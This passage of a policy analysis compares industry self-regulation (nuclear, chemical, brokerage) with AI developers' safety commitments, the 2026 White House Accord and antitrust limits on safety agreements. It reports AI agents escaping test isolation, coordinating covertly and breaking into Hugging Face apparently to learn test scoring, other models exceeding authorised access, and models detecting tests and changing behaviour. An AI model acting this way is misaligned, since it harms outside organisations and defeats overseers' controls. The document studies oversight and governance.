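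Neither result shows that outside audits are useless, because the auditors checked a company's management system, and a plant can have excellent paperwork without reducing its emissions. The certificate also carried no new penalty for polluting.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports better results. Nearly 1,200 plants now undergo outside audits. Since 2017, members have cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% and nitrogen oxides by 19%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2%, while the number of plants reporting them rose by 14%. These figures have no comparison group, and King and Lenox's work on the 1990s shows how misleading such figures can be.

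### FINRA and the stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is the Maloney Act of 1938, which allowed associations of stockbrokers to regulate their members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers could stay out of these associations and deal with the SEC directly until Congress ended that option in 1983. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to FINRA, which has more than 3,000 members.

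Expulsion is a stronger threat when membership is compulsory. A chemical company that leaves Responsible Care can keep making chemicals, whereas a broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public. FINRA can also fine firms, bar individuals from the industry and demand documents and testimony from its members. In 2021 it imposed its largest penalty up to then, ordering the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, including a $57 million fine, over system failures and misleading information.

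The SEC approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties, and it can also change the rules itself and punish FINRA for failing to enforce the law. Courts have also limited FINRA's powers. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines, so a broker who leaves the industry may never pay. In 2024 another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that expulsion by a private body without prior review probably violated the Constitution.

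Brokers share some of the cost of one another's failures by paying into a fund that compensates customers whose money or securities are missing when a brokerage collapses. After Bernard Madoff's fraud came to light in December 2008, the annual charge rose from a flat $150 to 0.25% of each member's net operating revenue.

Madoff's fraud is also FINRA's best-known failure. FINRA and its predecessor examined his brokerage regularly for years but missed the scheme, which he ran through a separate advisory business. They did worse with Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates from a bank in Antigua through a member firm. A special committee of FINRA's board found in 2009 that at least five sources had given credible warnings between 2003 and 2005. Public supervision did not make up for FINRA's weakness in the Madoff case, since the SEC had also received detailed warnings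 and investigated him without finding the fraud.

Critics also call FINRA too lenient and point out that its members' fees fund it. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of that half found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The figures suggest that FINRA leaves many risky people in the business. However, they come from disclosures that FINRA requires of brokers and publishes, so it gives the public more information than INPO does.

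### The threat of a law

In his article for Tuck, King says effective schemes have three things in common: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation (often by outsiders), and a forum for revising the rules. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how the threat alone can change what firms do. In their theory, people who want a stricter law must first bear the cost of organising and lobbying for it. Firms can prevent such a campaign by cleaning up just enough that it is no longer worth the cost.

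Firms have to do more voluntarily to prevent a new law when campaigning for one costs the public less. In a simplified example with invented figures, a law would bring the public benefits worth $60 million, and campaigning for it would cost $20 million. If firms voluntarily provide benefits worth $41 million, the law would add only $19 million, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public gets $41 million, compared with the $40 million it would have had from the law after paying for the campaign. But if campaigning costs $60 million or more, the firms can do nothing and still face no law.

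Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea with data on toxic releases, using growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation had become more likely. Firms cut their releases where membership grew. The evidence is indirect, since members may also put pressure on a local plant as customers, neighbours or employees, and the firm could be responding to that pressure rather than to the threat of a law.

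Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked which firms keep such promises. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to find and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had a poor record of obeying the law or had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. A government that extracts promises by threatening firms and then fails to inspect them may therefore achieve very little. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

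Some voluntary programmes may have done better than Responsible Care. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that researchers disagree about such programmes, with some finding that they cut pollution considerably. Some of the favourable evidence concerns the 33/50 Program, under which companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by 33% and then by 50%. The Environmental Protection Agency ran that programme, and anyone could check its numerical targets against the federal register.

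### Conditions that mattered more than the number of firms

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical makers | Stockbrokers | Leading US AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Several dozen | 130–160 in King and Lenox's study | Over 3,000 | About five |
| Harm from another firm's failure | Public distrust, shared liability | Public distrust | Shared compensation fund | Public distrust |
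| Who can see a breach | INPO and NRC inspectors | The firm, plus auditors from 2005 | FINRA and SEC examiners | The firm and the auditor it hires |
| Who can punish it | NRC, insurers, other utilities | The association, by expulsion | FINRA and the SEC | Perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, for deception |
| Public authority behind the scheme | Licensing by the NRC | None | SEC approval and review | None |

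Having few members does not seem to be the main reason self-regulation works. FINRA regularly punishes its members, while Responsible Care, with about a twentieth as many, had not expelled anyone for breaking its codes in its first decade. Three industries cannot settle the question, and INPO did have fewer firms than Responsible Care. But INPO also had a regulator that could close a plant, and its members had little reason to undercut one another. In the 1980s most utilities had a local monopoly and charged prices that a state commission approved, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. AI developers compete for the same customers and can lose sales if they are delayed by a few months.

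The AI industry shares the nuclear industry's fear of collective disgrace, and *Live Science*'s description of AI firms as hostages of one another echoes Rees's title. Chemical makers had the same fear after Bhopal, but they adopted a code without improving faster. King and Lenox explain that when firms want to protect their reputation, an association can work on public opinion instead of the underlying problem. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each firm a reason to free-ride.

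A shared liability pool, which AI does not have, would make that fear more concrete. If every leading developer had to contribute to the cost of another's disaster, each would have a direct financial reason to want its rivals inspected.

Researchers would also find it hard to repeat King and Lenox's study for AI. Federal law made every large chemical plant report its emissions to a register, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care. Without that register, the halving of the industry's pollution would have looked like proof that the scheme worked. AI developers publish test results for their own models, but no compulsory public register of failures lets outsiders compare firms that joined a safety agreement with firms that did not.

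The White House Accord of September 2026 requires an outside auditor, but each company chooses its own, as the chemical makers did after 2005. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could instead send one team of inspectors to every member, as INPO does. But a developer that it expelled could go on selling its models the next day, so its penalties would lack the force that expulsion has for a stockbroker or a bad inspection has for a nuclear plant.

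## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

There is no public register of AI companies' failures to keep their commitments, so researchers have compared what the companies promised the White House in 2023 with what they later published. On average, the companies had documented about half of what they promised. Later evidence comes mostly from the companies' own policies and disclosures. In 2026, it included break-ins by AI systems at outside organisations and companies' costly decisions to stop work when no law required them to.

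### The 2023 White House commitments

Apple joined the fifteen original signatories in July 2024. All sixteen companies made the same eight promises, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, rewarding outsiders who report flaws and publishing what models can and cannot do. They also promised to protect model weights, the trained parameters that would let a thief run the model. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others then on the market. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

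Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024:

score = indicators met ÷ 30

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13%). The mean was 53%. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest. The team blames much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the promises, such as the one to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

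The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would also score zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for these scores, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

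Some high scores are equally hard to interpret. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, but half of the companies made no such models, and most of those got the points automatically. All 16 published their models' capabilities, which also helps to promote the models. The study therefore measures disclosure as much as conduct. It also cannot show whether a company did anything because of its promise, since the White House never asked for a record of what each company was already doing.

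### Whether the largest firms scored higher

The scores allow a rough test of whether the largest firms are less reliable. The table groups the companies by market value, compute and two features that Wang and colleagues examined. The first four averages are calculated from their scores.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Six big technology firms (Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta) | 6 | 58% |
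| All others | 10 | 51% |
| Largest owners of compute that signed (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta) | 4 | 71% |
| All others | 12 | 48% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 45% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74% |
| Non-members | 10 | 41% |

Market value is a poor predictor of how well a company kept its voluntary safety commitments. Nvidia scored 50% and Apple 13%, though Apple had only five months to document its work. The two highest-scoring companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not publicly traded.

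Compute is a better predictor of a company's score. Google scored 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each, the same order as in Epoch AI's estimates of who owned the most chips a year later. Oracle, the fifth-largest owner, never signed the commitments.

The White House wrote the voluntary commitments with developers of leading models in mind, and those developers need a lot of compute. Companies that mostly build products on other firms' models had less to report. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, also publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped its members. A better record among companies that own chips therefore does not show that owning chips makes a company careful.

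The data also cannot separate the effect of signing early from the effect of belonging to the Forum, because the July signers were the Forum's six members and one other company, Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early did not by itself guarantee a high score.

These results are evidence against a simple version of the critics' argument, in which the most powerful firms are the least likely to keep their word. They are weaker evidence about premise 3, which concerns the whole industry, because all 16 companies worked in the same concentrated industry and nobody can observe how they would have behaved in one with hundreds of equal rivals.

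### Company safety frameworks

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more demanding promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. However, each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

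Anthropic already had such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and keeps a public history of it (Anthropic, 2026). In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests to six months.

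Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, and a delay of a few days is minor. But the company itself made the rule, found the breach, decided how much it mattered and relaxed the rule.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions loosened the policy and others tightened it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers.

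Outside assessments from 2025 and 2026 are mostly critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the April 2025 version as clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially on models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally didn't state how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

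Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from American rules on medical devices to the EU's AI Act. Rost describes the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as the weakest institutional design of the six, although they govern the most capable systems. Rost also doubts that more disclosure would fix this, because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. These are one analyst's judgements, and Rost asks for others to repeat the comparison.

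Some of the commitments in these frameworks are no longer voluntary. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how it meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go further than the law. Where the law now requires what a company had promised, keeping the promise is weaker evidence that the industry can regulate itself.

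### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety rules take competitors into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model, and also while it develops a Critical one.

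Section 4.3 of the April 2025 version allows an exception. If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and may then act only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
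- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentioned only a rival that "releases" such a system, but the clause in the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it.

Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 3. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 4. A rival with the same clause could not use this drop to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. The clause therefore would not lead firms to keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, but the least careful firm would set the minimum for everyone. The first condition might not prevent this, since several firms could each add a risk that seemed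 small on its own.

Anthropic made a larger change. It had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this commitment with promises that depend on competitors. The first two promises cover "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

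| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
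| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could make at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still contains an appendix on competitors. None of the promises in it applies if a close rival is careless and there is no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy. The company made explicit in April that it remains free to pause, but it has not promised to. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve.

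Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if others made no similar commitments.

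The economics of repeated games gives this defence some support, because a promise that depends on rivals' conduct gives those rivals a reason to be careful too. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about *all* the relevant competitors. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, all four would do so only 41% of the time. With two, the figure would be 64%, so this kind of promise works better in a more concentrated industry.

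It is harder to reconcile with the promise not to develop or release an intolerably risky model, which Anthropic also signed in Seoul. That promise has no exception for careless rivals, although a company that sets its own thresholds could perhaps add one.

### Breaches of outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a brief investigation published in August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

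Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI, whose controls had failed, found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests, with some of the break-ins dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By the end of September, Mascellino had listed four cases of unauthorised access by Anthropic's models, along with incidents during tests at OpenAI and Meta.

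A break-in does not necessarily mean that a company has broken a promise. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, and these incidents fell well short of that. But they are evidence about whether a developer can tell when its own controls are working, which all the frameworks depend on.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might already have reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework at that point, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

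Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The best evidence for self-regulation comes from the same months. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training in August. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models, which Constantin says increased its compute use by about 20%. In September an agent in training reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models.

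According to Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September. The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls in place by November. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weaknesses first. It monitors all internal model use that involves tools. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. These changes are substantial, but they are self-reported.

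In August, Anthropic also slowed down, stopping outside cybersecurity tests and pausing its riskier training for several weeks. It later delayed the first stage of training new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. This account comes from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch.

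Some of the industry's leaders wanted everyone to slow down. When Amodei called for this in September, he also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same at his company. Evaluators working there could notice a skipped test that a published report leaves out. Kinnard reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, played down the danger and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

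### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September put that idea of individual responsibility into a shared text. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of it. The table lists the four layers of control that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised, alongside the dates they later agreed to, as CNA reported them.

| Layer | Promise of 29 September | Date agreed on 3 December |
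|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
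| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other layers and receive their reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The accord sets no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit, though it says that turning the steps into law "over time" may make sense.

Of the five largest owners of compute, Google and Meta signed, but Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, did attend the White House lunch that day. The five American developers that Epoch AI counts as the largest users of compute are all covered. But Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which supply compute, have not promised to act if a customer fails its audit.

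Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each kind of company and open to public checking. The December dates make the accord more precise than the 2023 promises, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, makes the same commitments as OpenAI. Under the quoted text, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board committee, and no one is required to publish them.

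The accord's effect will depend heavily on the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. The chemical makers' certificates had a similar weakness because they covered management rather than emissions.

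Anthropic's own policy sets a higher standard of independence than the accord in one respect. Its outside reviewers may have no financial interest in the company, and their survival should not depend on continued work for Anthropic and similar firms. The accord specifies only an "independent" auditor, so a company could satisfy it by hiring a firm that hopes to be rehired the next year.

### Whether self-interest and reputation are enough

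Trump defended the accord by saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The argument is that a developer whose models attack other people's computers will lose the trust of customers, investors and employees, so it has strong reason to prevent such attacks without being forced to.

OpenAI's behaviour after July fits the argument well. It gave up computing capacity, training time and a finished model, although no American law required it to. It continued even when the threat of federal regulation seemed to recede. On the day of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, yet OpenAI was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra in November. A firm that cared only about getting ahead would probably have released it.

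But OpenAI acted only after its agents had attacked another company. Fear of a damaged reputation had not been enough to make either OpenAI or Anthropic secure its tests beforehand. That failure matters little if early accidents are small and firms learn from them, but it matters a great deal if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe.

Reputation also restrains companies only when outsiders learn what they did. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it. But if a developer shortens a safety test to save a month, no victim will complain, and outsiders may never learn of it unless something goes wrong. Evaluators embedded in the company could help if they are free to publish what they see.

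It is also hard to tell how far the pauses were voluntary, because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the leading developers, and California and the EU had laws in force. The companies may have paused partly in response to the threat of stricter laws, as Maxwell and colleagues' theory would predict.

Restraint also put the firms that showed it at a disadvantage. OpenAI said that its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. This is a free-rider problem. Huang's and Zuckerberg's companies have no reason to accept the same disadvantage if the two men are right about the risks, and may not accept it even if they are wrong.

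On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for tighter rules on advanced AI and cited their own pauses in support (Grande, 2026). A defender of self-regulation could cite the same pauses as evidence that such rules are unnecessary, and the companies may have commercial motives for wanting rules that bind their rivals. Still, the two firms with the best scores for keeping their 2023 promises do not think each company's own restraint is enough.

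OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to prove that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. InfoCom reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between developers and don't reflect some kinds of improvement. OpenAI published its own figures, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

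## Antitrust law and safety agreements between large AI firms

OpenAI and its rivals might break the law if they agreed on common limits for AI. Antitrust law, known elsewhere as competition law, generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or when they will sell it. A safety agreement is more effective when it covers more of the industry, but it then also leaves customers with fewer alternatives if the members slow down for the wrong reasons.

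In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines saying they would normally not challenge a collaboration if its members had no more than 20% of the market or, for joint research, if at least three independent rivals could do the same kind of work. Collaborations between large AI firms could easily fall outside these limits. Among the five leading American developers, OpenAI alone had more than 20% of the compute at the end of 2025. Three of the five are founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, so only two are outside it. If those three founders acted as one firm for some decision, the HHI of the five would be about 5,800 instead of 2,200.

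The agencies withdrew the guidelines in late 2024. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the withdrawal has added to the legal uncertainty. Its authors work through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of a bill to exempt safety agreements.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints.

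1. Did the firms agree? A company that acts alone does not violate section 1, so OpenAI could lawfully shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies may also watch their rivals and copy them, provided they reach no understanding. That leaves room for promises like Anthropic's, which depend on what competitors do, although a public statement that invites rivals to slow down could become evidence of an agreement.
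2. Is the agreement unlawful in itself? Lawyers call such agreements illegal "per se". They include fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and limiting output. The plaintiff does not have to show that the agreement did any harm, and the defendants may not argue that it did good.
3. If not, what are its effects? Under this "rule of reason", the plaintiff must show harm to competition in a relevant market. The defendants can reply that the agreement also helps competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have brought the same benefit.

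Sharing information about a threat usually falls under the third question. A developer that learns of a flaw can fix its own model and keep competing on price, quality and release dates. An agreement to limit training or release looks much more like a limit on output, because it removes a product that customers might have bought.

Misjudging whether an agreement is lawful can be expensive. The Justice Department can prosecute the clearest violations as crimes, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, with each participant liable for the whole amount. If customers proved that a joint delay had cost them $1 billion, any one of the firms could owe $3 billion. A 5% chance of owing that much is an expected loss of $150 million, so a company lawyer who was 95% sure that a project was lawful might still advise against it.

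### Safety as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public with bad designs. The Court held that defendants could not rely on "the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". It reasoned that an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Sherman Act, because so many products can cause serious harm, and that Congress has to deal with the problem if competition makes a product too dangerous.

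The argument for a joint pause in AI is very similar, since it is also based on the claim that competition leads firms to neglect safety. Developers would do better to argue that an agreement helps competition. A shared test, for example, could let customers compare models, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. It is much harder to argue that a joint delay helps competition, because its purpose is to stop firms from competing on speed.

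*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned the misuse of a private safety standard. The National Fire Protection Association writes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. A company wanted the code to allow plastic conduit (conduit is the piping that protects electrical wires). Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers were not immune from an antitrust suit just because governments adopted the code. But it recognised that private safety standards can help competition when they are based on expert judgement and the procedure prevents members with commercial interests from biasing the result.

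Companies may generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, because antitrust law does not normally punish requests to government. An official's approval of a private agreement gives much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to prop up prices by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved. The White House's support for the September Accord therefore would not by itself protect the signatories if they later agreed to a joint delay.

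### The European rules

American developers also sell in Europe, where Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the scheme. The car makers had met to discuss technical questions, much as AI developers would to reach a safety agreement.

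Article 101 gives firms more room than American law does to justify an agreement by benefits such as technical progress. The firms must prove that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable and that enough competition remains. A pact among all the leading developers would be hard to reconcile with the last condition. An exemption from Congress would not bind the European Commission.

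### Four agreements in order of legal risk

Sharing information about security flaws carries the least antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said they did not regard antitrust law as a barrier to legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, the statement covered technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, rather than prices, customers or business plans. Congress added legal protection for such sharing in 2015.

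AI developers need to share information about attacks because each company sees only those on its own systems. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) gives the example of Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. This is "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Comparing suspicious accounts, network addresses and patterns of use would help companies detect it. The legal risk rises if the companies also agree which customers to cut off, because a joint refusal to deal can be an unlawful boycott. They can avoid much of that risk by sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself whom to cut off.

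Shared tests are somewhat riskier because a developer that fails could lose customers. *Allied Tube* suggests that the main danger lies in how the tests are set. A 2004 federal law gives standards bodies some protection if their procedures are open and balanced and allow appeals. Courts must then apply the rule of reason to their work. A body in which three developers write tests for all the others would have trouble qualifying. Outside experts, published reasons and votes for smaller companies would make its tests easier to defend.

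The largest risk of a common auditor is that confidential plans reach competitors. An auditor that knew every developer's test results and release dates could coordinate the developers without their meeting. In 2015, an American appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing agreement among five book publishers, although Apple sold their e-books and was not a competing publisher. The auditor could reduce the risk by reporting only whether each company had passed. Using separate auditors, which the September Accord allows, avoids this problem but loses the consistency of a single auditor.

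Whether a safety agreement is legal also depends on the penalty for failing an audit. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buyers' cooperative did not automatically break antitrust law by expelling a member. It would treat an expulsion more severely if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its rivals needed to compete. The planned Standards Authority could therefore expel a developer with fairly little legal risk if expulsion did little damage. If the members also refused to sell the developer chips or computing time, the penalty would be much stronger and much more likely to break the law.

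A joint delay of training or release is the riskiest of the four. Just Security describes two cases in which one might serve the public. Several companies might want to give the government more than the 30 days for testing that an executive order asks for, but each might fear falling behind competitors if it acted alone. Or they might all at first release new models only to trusted customers so that Chinese labs could not distil them, which would work only if every company with a comparable model took part. Just Security warns that a court could treat such coordination as a limit on output that is unlawful in itself.

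The companies would have a better defence if the delay were a necessary part of another lawful project, since courts often apply the rule of reason to such "ancillary" restrictions. For example, five developers repairing a flaw that all their models shared might agree not to release new models until the repair was ready. They could point to a specific project and an end date, which a general slowdown until safety research catches up would lack.

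### The request for an exemption

The congressional effort began before the autumn dispute. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains a June draft by Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican. On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with a companion bill in the House.

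All three versions would exempt companies that share information or help one another to reduce listed dangers. The dangers include theft by China or another hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. The versions differ more on joint delays.

| | House draft, 18 June | Senate amendment, 13 July | Bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
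| What it exempts | Sharing information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Sharing information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Coordinating or agreeing on the delay itself |
| Who must get notice first | Attorney General and FTC | Attorney General | Head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| What lets the government seek to stop it | Either agency decides that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | The Attorney General decides the same | The companies cannot prove good faith and a safety purpose, or the Attorney General shows that their actions will probably increase the overall danger |

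The bill became more favourable to the companies between June and late July. It now explicitly covers the agreement to delay, and the companies no longer lose their protection just because an official judges that they are unreasonably harming competition. They must notify the department but do not need its approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, does not require companies to let smaller developers take part, and keeps the notices secret from the public.

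Companies would still have to prove that they acted for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed danger. The bill allows other motives only in an "insubstantial part" of their action. A company that would also save money or protect its lead by slowing down would find this hard to prove.

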